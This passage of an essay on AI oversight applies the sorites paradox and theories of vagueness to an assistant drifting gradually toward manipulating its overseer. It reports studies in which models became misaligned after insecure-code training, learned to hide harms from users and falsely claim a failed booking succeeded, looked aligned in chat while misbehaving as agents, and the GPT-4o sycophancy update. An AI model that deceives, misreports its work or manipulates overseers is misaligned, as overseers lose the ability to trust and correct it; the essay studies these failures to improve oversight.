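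Oddly, training a model on bad medical advice can make it more self-interested. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behavior changes a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In the best-known example, which Kaplan summarizes, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to assert, among other things, that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when it was presented in the training examples as being for educational use.

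The effect varies a great deal. According to Kaplan's summary, a later study by Dickson repeated the insecure-code training on nine open models and found misaligned answers in only 0.68 percent of cases, compared with 0.07 percent without the training. Kaplan estimates that distinguishing between rates this low, such as 0.4 and 0.9 percent, would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

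A narrow change can still be a large one, which matters for the sorites argument. An update meant only to change how the assistant writes code could also change how it reports risks to its overseer.

Testing more widely helps only if the tests resemble the situations where the model will be used. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks and had become more generally misaligned. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked aligned in conversation but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent.

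### Successive commercial releases

Deployed models don't always get less safe from one release to the next. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of models from each of four companies on the same 726 prompts, which 26 specialists wrote to elicit harmful answers. Half of the prompts combined text with an image, and the other half made the same requests in text alone. Human raters judged how harmful each response was without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

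| Models | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models than against their predecessors, but less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o to prompts with images but slightly less vulnerable to text-only prompts.

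These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different figures for the older models, including a rate of 4.3 percent for GPT-4o on text prompts. If that rate were correct, GPT-4o's successor would show a sharp decline instead of a slight improvement. The changes that Ford and colleagues report for each family fit the appendix figures.

The paper calls these differences "alignment drift", but comparing two generations per model family can't show a trend. The steps are also large, because a company may change a model's design, training data and safety training between generations. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often than the old ones, and a refusal always counts as harmless, so part of their apparent decline in harmlessness may come from greater willingness to answer. The results are mainly useful as evidence against assuming that repeated change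 always pushes safety in the same direction.

### Training on users' approval

Refusing a harmful request is very different from manipulating an overseer. Williams and Carroll's experiments with simulated users come closer to manipulation because the model's score depended on the users' approval. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in rounds, each based on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest replies.

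In one setting, which resembles the memo example, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, and they rated the model's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, and many more users went ahead. In another setting, the model's attempt to book a ticket failed, but the user couldn't see that. Since users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

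The model initially behaved almost entirely well, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. This supports the argument that selection for approval pushes a model in one direction. However, the series had only a few large steps, so the results don't show whether an overseer who examined the model after every small update would have noticed a change.

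Standard tests might not have revealed the manipulation, because the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and Carroll mixed safety examples into the training, the models did better on safety tests but kept most of their harmful behavior. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

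The experiments used a small model from 2024, and language models played the users. Williams and Carroll designed the feedback to be exploitable, though they argue that a small minority of real users would respond similarly. The simulated users were only partly overseers, because their ratings of single replies influenced the next version of the model but they had no say in whether to release it.

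### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

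OpenAI's developers often test many small training changes separately and then combine them into one model. The GPT-4o update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

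This was a combination of changes rather than a chain of them. Suppose three changes each raise a measure of flattery by one point, and the developer rejects any new version that scores more than two points above the current one. Each change passes when tested alone. If the developer combines all three in one release, the new version scores three points higher and fails. If he releases them one after another and compares each version only with the one before it, all three pass. The changes may also interact, so that their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

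OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. The model did well on the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results, released the update, and later said this was the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the test results are good. Launch decisions therefore depend more on whether the testers' sense of what is normal stays the same from one version to the next.

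## How an overseer's judgment moves along the series

An overseer's sense of what is normal can shift along with the system she reviews. Suppose she would have rejected policy 50 of the memo-writing assistant in her first month but approves it two years later. The policy is the same, so her standard has changed. The cause could be the order in which she saw the versions, a change in how common manipulative memos are, or the assistant's influence on her.

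### The order of the cases

Suppose the overseer would reject every policy above 50 if she saw the policies in random order. If she starts at policy 0 and works upwards, she might keep saying "acceptable" until policy 60. If she starts at policy 100 and works down, she might keep saying "manipulative" until policy 40. Researchers call this persistence of the first category *hysteresis*. The opposite effect, *enhanced contrast*, would make her switch early, at about policy 40 on the way up and policy 60 on the way down. She would therefore be slower to catch a drifting assistant under hysteresis and quicker under enhanced contrast.

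Diana Raffman tested people on series of colors between blue and green. According to Égré, in *Soritical Series and Fisher Series*, where they switched depended on which direction they went through the series. Raffman's *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* reports an experiment that varied only the order and found both hysteresis and enhanced contrast.

In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013) considered the earlier evidence indirect and noted that it came from only a few people. They ran two studies with colored squares near the border between green and blue or between yellow and orange. They looked for hysteresis but mainly found enhanced contrast, both when people chose between two color names and when they answered yes or no about one.

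The experiments with colored squares don't justify concluding that overseers will catch drift early. Participants see the squares in quick succession and have no stake in their previous answers, whereas an overseer may see new versions months apart and have to defend her earlier approvals. The experiments are better evidence that order affects judgment than of whether it would make an overseer stricter or more lenient.

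According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raffman also hypothesizes that a speaker who changes her answer at one item becomes disposed to reclassify some of the earlier items she had just accepted. If overseers do the same, one who first says "manipulative" at policy 53 might now also reject policy 50. Restoring policy 52 would then leave her with a version she no longer accepts, so she should review several earlier versions again before choosing one.

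On the same account, people put two neighboring items in the same category when they judge them as a pair, even if they would separate them when judging each alone. An overseer who always sees a new version next to the previous one is therefore likely to give both the same verdict.

### Halpern's model of reports

*Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern, 2018) explains how the same person can give different verdicts on the same case. In Halpern's model, a report depends on the object and on the observer's state. That state can include how the object looks to her, where she currently draws the line and how many times someone has already asked her.

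One of his examples is a robot that tastes coffee. Its sensor reads 0 for a cup with 0 to 9 grains of sugar, 1 for 10 to 19 grains, and so on, but it can be off by up to four grains. A cup with $n$ grains therefore gives a reading between

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-4}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{n+4}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Two cups with the same amount of sugar can give readings one apart, so the robot reports a difference only if the readings are at least two apart. It then never reports a difference between cups that differ by one grain, and always reports one if they differ by 28 grains or more. (Halpern gives the second figure as eighteen, but by his formula the readings could then still be only one apart.)

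The robot's readings change along a series of ever sweeter cups, but it reports no difference between neighboring cups because it follows a rule that a gap of one is noise. An overseer may likewise notice that each memo seems a little more one-sided than the last and dismiss the impression each time.

Halpern applies the model to the sorites by restating its main premise as a claim about reports. If $R(A)$ means that the overseer reports a memo as acceptable, the premise becomes

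$$R(A) \Rightarrow [\text{omit two more facts}]\,R(A).$$

The premise is that if she accepts the memo now, she will still accept it after the assistant leaves out two more facts. Each step changes her as well as the memo, because she has now answered one more question. Halpern suspects the premise is true the first time she is asked, since a person who has just made up her mind is unlikely to change it over so little. He thinks people accept the premise because they imagine that first question rather than the fiftieth. If she ends up rejecting policy 100, the premise has to fail somewhere in the series, but the place can vary with her state, so there need not be a policy at which she would always switch.

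This is a conjecture about psychology that Halpern doesn't test. He also assumes that an observer will always deny that a single grain is a heap. The corresponding assumption, that an overseer will still reject policy 100 when she reaches it, is less certain.

Developers can still use the model to look for clear cases. Halpern counts something as "definitely" true for an observer if she would judge it true in every state, given the same objective facts. A developer could have the overseer judge the same memo on different days and after reading different memos. If she accepts it every time, it is probably a clear case for her, and if her answer varies, it is probably borderline.

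### The interval between looks

*An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (Tzouvaras, 2026) models how an observer's verdict depends on when she looks. In this model, an object changes *imperceptibly* if anyone who looks at it at two consecutive moments gives the same verdict both times. An observer who never looks away therefore never changes her verdict. She can change it only across a "watching gap", a period in which she isn't looking. For example, people notice that a friend they haven't seen for years has aged, but not that a spouse they see every day has.

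This is doubtful as a solution to the paradox. In the model, an observer can change her verdict after missing a single moment, when only two grains have fallen instead of one. If one grain can't make a difference to her, it is hard to see why two should. Tzouvaras consulted researchers on attention and vision, one of whom explained that the eye tires if it stays on one point. That makes it plausible that people often look away, but not that they change their verdicts only when they look away.

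The interval between looks still matters. Tzouvaras points out that if a machine pours one grain of sand per millisecond and an observer looks once a second, 1,000 grains arrive between looks, and she may well see a difference. An overseer who reviews every version of the assistant finds two more omissions each time, while a colleague who reviews every twentieth version finds 40 more. The colleague is more likely to notice the drift, but 19 versions may go into use before he looks. The developer needs both kinds of review, preferably by different people, because someone who has seen every version is in the same position as the spouse.

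### When bad cases become rare or common

An overseer's standard can also depend on how many bad cases she sees. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group, the researchers then reduced that share in stages to 6 percent. By the end, this group called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. For the other group, the share stayed at half, and their judgments hardly changed.

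The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared when the researchers told people that blue dots would become less common, and when their share fell suddenly instead of gradually. It also appeared when they asked people to judge the same color the same way throughout and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The offer seems to have weakened the effect, but the request alone did not.

In another experiment, closer to an overseer's work, people acted as an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If better training made manipulative memos rare, an overseer might similarly start rejecting borderline memos that she used to approve. This would work against drift, but she might also fail to notice that the assistant had improved, which is the consequence that most concerns Levari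 and colleagues.

When the researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 percent, people became less likely to call the intermediate dots blue. This direction is the more dangerous one for an overseer. As the assistant drifts and manipulative memos become common, she may start to approve borderline memos she would once have rejected. If the assistant were improving instead, the effect would make her stricter.

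The evidence for increasing leniency is thinner, since it comes from 22 students judging dots. The shifts in the dot experiments occurred mainly in the middle of the range. They suggest that a change in prevalence can change where an overseer draws the line among borderline memos, but not that it would make her accept a memo that hides every objection.

### Shuffled reviews of distant versions

A developer can reduce these effects by saving memos from widely separated versions, removing the version labels, shuffling the memos and giving them to several reviewers, each in a different order. Each memo may still influence a reviewer's verdict on the next, but that influence no longer systematically favors newer or older versions. Without labels, reviewers can't judge a version leniently because they approved it before. If every session also contains the same proportions of clear and borderline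 memos, a change in prevalence can't shift the reviewers' standard from one session to the next.

Including old memos also shows whether the reviewers have changed. Suppose that two years ago they called 30 percent of a set of memos from one version manipulative. Today, in a shuffled session, they call 18 percent of the same memos manipulative, and 22 percent of a comparable set from the current version. The old memos are the same, so apart from chance, the fall from 30 to 18 percent comes from the reviewers. By their present standard, the current version is worse than the old one. Someone who compared today's 22 percent with the old 30 percent would instead conclude that the assistant had improved.

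The reviewers still need a list of the facts each memo leaves out. They may also recognize a version by its style, which would make removing the labels less effective.

Keeping the mix of memos constant makes the standard consistent, but not necessarily correct. Levari and colleagues remark that "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer, so they can't say that people got better or worse at the task. Borderline memos have no objectively correct answer either. Reviewers may become lenient in a session with many clear cases of manipulation and strict in one with few, and neither standard is the true one. The developer has to choose a mix and keep to it.

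### AI judges

A developer might use a language model instead of a person to judge the memos. If the model's weights and instructions stay the same and it reads each memo in a new conversation, it has no memory of earlier memos, so neither their order nor how common each kind is can affect its verdict. If the developer puts many memos into one conversation, the earlier ones can affect the verdicts on later ones. A model that compares two memos may also favor the one it reads first. The developer can check for both problems by giving the model the same memos in a different order, and should also repeat some in the same order to see how much the verdicts vary by chance.

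An AI judge's standard can change abruptly when the developer replaces or retrains it. To check for this, he can have the old and new judges score the same stored memos. If he trains each new judge on the overseer's recent decisions, it will also learn any leniency she has acquired. Agreement between the judge and the overseer would then be poor evidence that either has kept to the original standard.

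### When the overseer's preferences have changed

Shuffling and removing labels can't correct for an assistant that has changed what the overseer wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences partly by interacting with the world, including with AI systems, and even by answering questions about what they want, rather than having fixed preferences for an AI system to discover.

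Some of the psychological research that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that approving a version could change the overseer's view of it. After people choose between two options, they often value the chosen one more, particularly if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. An overseer is likely to be uncertain about a borderline version, so she may like it better once she has approved it. People also tend to persist with a failing course of action after investing in it. These findings concern choices in general, so how strongly they apply to AI oversight is an open question.

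The assistant's memos could change her preferences further. Suppose after two years of ever shorter lists of objections, she finds complete memos tedious and sincerely prefers one-sided ones. In a shuffled review, she would rate the latest version best. Her new ratings of old memos would show that her standard had changed, but not whether it had changed for a good reason. She may have learned from experience that most objections don't matter, or she may believe this only because the assistant hid the ones that did.

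An auditor can sometimes tell which it is by checking the beliefs behind the new preference. If the overseer thinks objections rarely matter, the auditor can count how many of the plans she approved failed for reasons the assistant knew but left out. The developer could also randomly assign overseers to receive complete or one-sided memos. If only those who receive one-sided memos come to prefer them, the omissions are probably the cause. The auditor could also compare the overseer's judgment with that of a reviewer who has never used the assistant, but the reviewer may not know things the overseer has rightly learned.

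Kanwal and Tran want people's preferences to develop in ways that they endorse on reflection, that rest on good information and that stay within limits on manipulation. The overseer's endorsement is weak evidence on its own, because she would be judging the change by the preferences it produced. Judging it only by her earlier preferences would be no better, because it would count every change of mind as a loss, even one based on good evidence. The auditor's wording can also affect her answer. In an experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite, people favored a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the probabilities were the same.

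The hardest case is one in which she has no false beliefs to correct. Suppose the auditor shows her every omission and every failed plan, and she still prefers the one-sided memos because she has come to value quick decisions over careful ones. She would once have been appalled by that preference, but her preferences may have changed in steps as small as those between neighboring policies, so neither she nor the auditor can point to the memo that went too far. Her organization would have been better off if it had recorded what she wanted from the memos before she began using the assistant, and had required someone who doesn't work with the assistant to approve any change to that record.

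## If manipulation has a sharp but unknowable boundary

An overseer whose standards never changed would still need an answer to the sorites argument. The simplest comes from *epistemicism*, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is just our ignorance of where those boundaries are. Suppose again that acceptable influence ends between policies 52 and 53. One premise of the argument is then false, but nobody can find out which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces epistemicism to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus in the third century BC. Its best-known modern defenders are Roy Sorensen and Timothy Williamson.

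The main advantage of epistemicism is that it keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false, including "policy 50 is manipulative". Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, quotes Williamson's opinion that this logic is so much simpler and more successful than its rivals that it would be sensible to keep it and accept hidden boundaries, even if he couldn't fault the objections.

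### Two arguments for a hidden line

Williamson also argues that denying the sharp boundary leads to a contradiction. Suppose someone claims that neither "policy 50 is manipulative" nor "policy 50 is not manipulative" is true. Calling a statement true seems to add nothing to making it. So if "policy 50 is manipulative" isn't true, policy 50 is not manipulative. But if "policy 50 is not manipulative" isn't true either, it is not the case that policy 50 is not manipulative.

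Wright answers that a borderline case is one that nothing has settled, not necessarily one where neither statement is true. Two competent judges may therefore disagree about policy 50 without either being at fault. Because an unsettled case is compatible with either verdict, the contradiction doesn't arise.

Sorensen's argument concerns two identical people who grow at the same rate, but one starts slightly earlier. Suppose instead that two identical assistants drift toward manipulation at the same rate, one a second ahead of the other. The one that starts first should become manipulative first, so at some moment it is manipulative and the other isn't. The head start could be as short as one likes, so "manipulative" must have an exact boundary.

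Wright objects that whatever starts first finishes first only if the end of the process is at least as precisely defined as its start. The start of drift is precisely defined, since an assistant begins to drift as soon as it omits more than it used to, but the point at which it becomes manipulative is precise only if epistemicism is already true. Neither argument is therefore conclusive, but an overseer can still ask what she should do if manipulation has a sharp boundary that she cannot know.

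### The margin for error

Epistemicists have to explain why nobody can find the line. Williamson's explanation is based on *inexact knowledge*. Someone who judges the height of trees by eye, and is often wrong by a metre, can know that a 15-metre tree is over 10 metres tall. If a tree is 10.1 metres tall, he may still believe that it is over 10 metres, but he will be right only by luck, because he lacks the margin for error that knowledge requires.

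Write $K$ for "the overseer knows that". For the memo policies, the simplest *margin-for-error principle* is

$$K\,A(k) \rightarrow A(k+1).$$

If someone knows that a policy is acceptable, then the next, slightly worse policy is acceptable too. It follows that she can't know where the line between acceptable and unacceptable policies is. Suppose she knew that policy 52 is acceptable and policy 53 is not. Since she knows that policy 52 is acceptable, policy 53 must be acceptable. But people can only know what is true, so policy 53 must also be unacceptable, which is a contradiction.

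A weakness of the comparison with trees is that the overseer may know exactly how many facts a memo leaves out. Dorr (2005) points out in *Williamson on Epistemicism* that an ordinary margin for error can't explain ignorance of something that could not have been otherwise, such as whether 100 grains can make a heap. Whether omitting 100 of the 200 facts is acceptable seems to be a question of this kind.

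Williamson answers that the error could come from the word's meaning. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he distinguishes "worldly" differences, such as a man having less hair, from "semantic" ones, such as people using "bald" slightly differently and so giving it a slightly different meaning. If people had used "manipulation" a little more strictly, the sentence "policy 50 is acceptable" might have been false even though the memos were exactly the same. Speakers can't tell the word's actual meaning from such close alternatives, so an overseer who calls policy 50 acceptable is at best right by luck.

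A margin of one policy is also too narrow to explain all of the ignorance. Wright notes that it explains why nobody can know where the line is, but it doesn't explain why the overseer also can't rule out places where the line isn't, such as between policies 45 and 46. If the line is actually between policies 52 and 53, and she knows only that policies up to about 30 are acceptable, the margin must be about 22 policies. That would explain why she can't rule out a line between 45 and 46, but the epistemicist then has to show that the meaning of "manipulation" could easily have differed by that much.

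Others reject the explanation altogether. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's reasoning for a margin fails in some cases of inexact knowledge, because the relevant quantity has the same value in all the close alternatives. Sorensen instead holds that we are ignorant because nothing in the world makes a borderline statement true or false, so an inquirer has nothing to detect. In *Knowledge within the Margin for Error* (2007), Williamson replies that Sorensen's criticism of his account picks out the wrong margin principles. On either Williamson's or Sorensen's explanation, an overseer can't find the line by looking harder.

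### Why this principle creates no paradox

The margin principle differs from the tolerance principle, $A(k) \rightarrow A(k+1)$, only by a $K$ in its antecedent, but that $K$ prevents the chain from forming. If the overseer knows that policy 0 is acceptable, the margin principle implies that policy 1 is acceptable. It doesn't imply that she *knows* this, which she would need to know to apply the principle again.

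All 100 instances of the margin principle can be true even though there is a line. Suppose again that the line comes after policy 52 and that she knows only that policies 0 to 30 are acceptable. For each policy up to 30, the next policy is acceptable, so the instance is true. For later policies, the "if" part is false, so the instance is true whether or not the next policy is acceptable. Raffman and Hyde (2025) report in *Notes to Sorites Paradox* that Williamson contrasts the margin principle with tolerance in this way.

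The paradox returns if anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Suppose the overseer knows the margin principle and draws every inference she can. If she knows that she knows policy 0 is acceptable, she can infer, and so come to know, that policy 1 is acceptable. If she also knows that she knows this, she can do the same for policy 2, and so on to policy 100. Williamson therefore denies that people who know something always know that they know it.

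### Stopping before the borderline cases

An overseer who approves only policies she knows to be acceptable will never approve one right next to the line. In the memo example, she stops at about policy 30. The drawback is that she rejects policies 31 to 52, which are also acceptable, though she can't know it.

Under the tolerance principle, the resemblance between policy 31 and policy 30, which she has approved, counts in favor of policy 31. Her margin rule instead makes similarity a reason to withhold approval when a policy resembles a slightly worse one that may be manipulative.

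Testing helps her apply this rule, up to a point. Suppose an audit estimates the percentage of omitted facts with an error of at most four points. A reading of 26 means the true figure is at most 30, so she can approve readings up to 26. If a better audit reduces the error to one point, she can approve readings up to 29. With a perfect audit she could approve readings up to 30 but no higher, because the remaining uncertainty is about where "manipulation" begins rather than about the assistant.

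The overseer could instead study how people use "manipulation". A survey might show her that she uses the word more loosely than everyone else, but it wouldn't locate the boundary. On Williamson's view, the boundary depends, in a way nobody knows, on how all speakers are disposed to use the word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nobody could check a proposed formula for turning usage into a boundary without already knowing where the boundary was.

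### An expected-loss calculation

Stopping at 30 makes sense if manipulation is bad enough, but an overseer may also care about what she gives up by stopping. If there is a sharp but unknown boundary, she can treat its position like any other unknown quantity. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) distinguishes such decisions under uncertainty from decisions where it is indeterminate which outcome an act will lead to. The calculation below applies only to decisions under uncertainty.

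Suppose the line is equally likely to be at each of the 40 steps between policies 30 and 70. Each step along the series is worth 1 point to the developer, perhaps because shorter memos save time, and ending beyond the line costs $C$ points. The expected value of stopping at policy $k$ is

$$V(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } k \le 30 \\ k - C\,\dfrac{k-30}{40} & \text{if } 30 \le k \le 70 \\ k - C & \text{if } k \ge 70. \end{cases}$$

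Each borderline step adds 1 point and has a 1 in 40 chance of crossing the line, so its expected loss is $C/40$, where $C$ is the loss from crossing. The table shows the results for three values of $C$.

| Cost of manipulation | Expected cost per borderline step | Stop at 30 | Stop at 50 | Stop at 70 | Stop at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 30 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
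| 20 | 0.5 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 80 |

If the penalty for manipulation is 100 points, the overseer should stop at policy 30. If it is 20, each borderline step gains more than it is expected to lose, so she should continue. After policy 70 she has certainly crossed the boundary and further steps risk no additional penalty, so by this calculation she should continue to policy 100.

With a penalty of 60 points, where the overseer stops depends on how far ahead she looks. Each borderline step loses half a point on average, so an overseer who considers one step at a time stops at policy 30. One who considers the whole series goes on to policy 100, which is worth 40 points, because the 30 steps after policy 70 gain more than the 20 points lost in the borderline steps.

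These results are absurd as advice about manipulation. They come from assuming that all manipulation is equally bad, so that hiding 71 percent of the objections is as bad as hiding all of them. Harm can increase gradually even if every statement about manipulation is either entirely true or entirely false. Suppose the first policy past the boundary does 20 points of harm and each later policy does 2 points more than the one before. Each step after policy 70 then loses a net point. Within the borderline range, the expected harm added by each step rises as the assistant becomes more likely to have already crossed the boundary. The step from 40 to 41 breaks even and later steps lose, so she should stop at 40.

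Dividing the series into smaller steps doesn't change the answer. If the developer splits each step into 100 updates, a borderline update has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of crossing the line. Crossing it loses 100 points, so the expected loss is 0.025 points, which is more than the 0.01 the update gains. An overseer who treats the loss as zero because it is so small should treat the gain as zero too.

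The equal probabilities are an assumption, and no test can confirm them. If the line is less likely to be near the ends of the range, the early borderline steps are safer. With a flat penalty of 100 points, for instance, a step with a 0.5 percent chance of crossing the line has an expected penalty of 0.5 points and is worth taking.

Some philosophers deny that such probabilities make sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field thinks a rational man can't even fear that he has just passed the threshold of being old. Epistemicists reply with an argument about bets. Suppose the overseer thinks that no step has any chance of being the line. She should then accept one cent for a promise to pay $100 if a particular step is the line. If she makes this bet on all 100 steps, she collects $1 and owes $100, even though nobody can say which bet she lost. The reply works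 only against someone who accepts that there is a line, because anyone who thinks there isn't one will say she owes nothing.

### What could fix the boundary?

The most common objection to epistemicism is that words get their meanings from how people use them, and nobody uses "manipulation" in a way that distinguishes policy 52 from policy 53. Williamson accepts that use determines meaning, in the sense that two communities that used a word in exactly the same way would mean the same thing by it. He denies that anyone has to be able to calculate the meaning from the use, and says that other theories don't make this calculation possible either. He compares the boundary to the weather months from now, which depends on countless small events that nobody can trace.

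In *What makes it a heap?* (1996), Williamson attributes much of the resistance to the epistemic view to an assumption about which truths people should be able to discover. LSE's *Thinking precisely about vagueness* (2014), an interview with Mahtani, uses the example of a newly coined word, "sprinkle", for a small amount of water. On the epistemic view, a single drop marks the word's boundary, and even the people who coined it can't know which drop. A developer who replaced "manipulation" with a new but equally vague term would have the same problem.

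Comparing meaning to the weather explains how a boundary could be hard to predict, but not why it would fall in one place rather than another. Speakers may be just as reluctant to call policy 50 manipulative as to deny that it is. Williamson replies that a statement is false by default if the way people use words doesn't make it true. Dorr doubts that this default can settle every such case. If people's use of the name "Kilimanjaro" fitted two slightly different areas of land equally well, the default wouldn't determine which one it named.

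The default also causes trouble in the memo example. If use doesn't make "policy 50 is manipulative" true, the default implies that policy 50 is not manipulative. But the same reasoning applied to "policy 50 is honest persuasion" implies that it is not honest persuasion. Across the whole borderline range, the default puts the end of acceptable influence near policy 70 if we start from "manipulative" and near policy 30 if we start from "honest persuasion". The epistemicist needs a reason to treat one of these terms as basic, and an overseer shouldn't use the default to decide doubtful cases in the assistant's favor.

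Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance* raises a different doubt, about whether people hesitate over borderline cases because they are ignorant of something. People hesitate to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy because they don't know. They also hesitate to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", but someone who knew all the relevant facts would seemingly hesitate too. An auditor with a full list of omissions is in a similar position with policy 50. The epistemicist answers that the auditor doesn't know all the relevant facts, since she doesn't know where the line is. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already believe there is a line.

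### Why should a hidden line matter morally?

Even if policy 53 is manipulative and policy 52 isn't, the overseer is hardly worse off for missing two more facts. It seems strange that a difference nobody can detect should separate wrong from right.

An epistemicist can agree that policies 52 and 53 are almost equally harmful. His view requires a sharp boundary for the word "manipulation", but not a sudden increase in harm at that boundary. The boundary can still matter when a rule uses the word. Williamson (2016) imagines a local council that charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place. Whether he has to pay a large fine might depend on what "heap" means. If a contract forbids manipulation, policy 53 may breach it even though policy 52 does not.

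The overseer has a reason to stop at 30 even if the line has no special moral importance, because the further the assistant goes, the more it hides and the less sure she can be that its influence is acceptable. She doesn't need to believe in the hidden line either. *When to think like an epistemicist* (Mosdell 2015) defends the formal commitments of epistemicism as good practical reasoning, not as metaphysical necessity. An overseer could likewise plan as if there were a line because it makes her more careful.

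### The edge of the margin

Stopping at the last policy that she knows to be acceptable raises the same problem again, because she may not be able to identify that policy. If knowledge requires a margin for error, so does knowing that one knows:

$$K\,K\,A(k) \rightarrow K\,A(k+1).$$

To know that she knows a policy is acceptable, she must also know that the next one is acceptable. Policy 30 is the last one she knows is acceptable, so she doesn't know that she knows this. She can therefore follow her rule without knowing that she has.

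She could retreat until she was sure of her own knowledge, but each further level of certainty requires another margin. If each of these margins is five policies wide, she can know that she knows only up to policy 25. Another level takes her back to policy 20, and the sixth retreat takes her to policy 0. An overseer who always demanded one more level would eventually be unable to approve even a complete memo.

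An infinite penalty for manipulation leads to the same conclusion. Any chance of crossing the line would then outweigh every gain, and no overseer can be certain that the line isn't somewhere before policy 30. With a finite penalty, she needs only a rough idea of where the danger begins. If the penalty is a flat 100 points, a step stops being worthwhile once its chance of crossing the line exceeds 1 percent. She may not be able to tell 0.9 percent from 1.1 percent, but this hardly matters, because either step changes the expected value by only a tenth of a point. If she is unsure whether the danger begins at 25 or at 30, she gives up at most five points by stopping at 25.

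## If borderline cases are indeterminate or a matter of degree

Epistemicists believe policy 50 either is or isn't manipulative, though nobody can know which. Many other philosophers think there is nothing to know, because the way people use "manipulation" leaves the question open. Some say the borderline cases are indeterminate, and others say manipulation is a matter of degree.

### Every way of making the word exact

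A *precisification* is one admissible way of making a vague word exact. In the memo example, each precisification of "manipulation" puts the cut-off at one of the 40 steps between policies 30 and 70. The last acceptable policy ranges from policy 30 on the strictest precisification to policy 69 on the most lenient.

*Supervaluationism* is the theory that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The classic statement is Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). On this theory, policy 20 is acceptable and policy 80 is manipulative, but "policy 50 is acceptable" is neither true nor false, because it is true on 20 of the 40 precisifications and false on the other 20.

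The tolerance principle is false on this theory. Each of the 40 precisifications has a last acceptable policy, so "some step crosses the line" is true on all of them. But the crossing comes at a different step on each, so it is not true of any particular step that it crosses the line. Of the 100 "if" premises in the sorites argument, 60 are true. The other 40, which cover the steps from policy 30 to policy 70, are each false on exactly one precisification and are therefore neither true nor false.

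"Some step crosses the line" can be true even though no particular step makes it true. Fine compares this with ambiguity. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whether "bank" means a riverbank or a place that keeps money. But if John went fishing, the first half is true only on the riverbank meaning and the second only on the money meaning. Fine also suggests that people find tolerance convincing because any particular cut-off looks arbitrary, like the exact number of straws that breaks a camel's back, and because the step that makes the principle false differs between precisifications.

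Critics reply that a theory of vagueness is supposed to deny that there is a cut-off. Supervaluationists answer that a boundary is sharp only if some particular step is the boundary on every precisification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosanna Keefe grants that such results are counterintuitive but thinks they are worth accepting because the theory does better overall than its rivals.

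### Approving only what every definition allows

Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, draws on supervaluationism to advise reasoning from a premise only if it is true on every precisification. The tolerance principle fails this test, but "if a policy is acceptable, so is one that omits less" passes because it is true wherever the cut-off lies. An overseer who has approved policy 25 can therefore return to policy 24 without further argument, but she can't move on to policy 26 just because it resembles policy 25.

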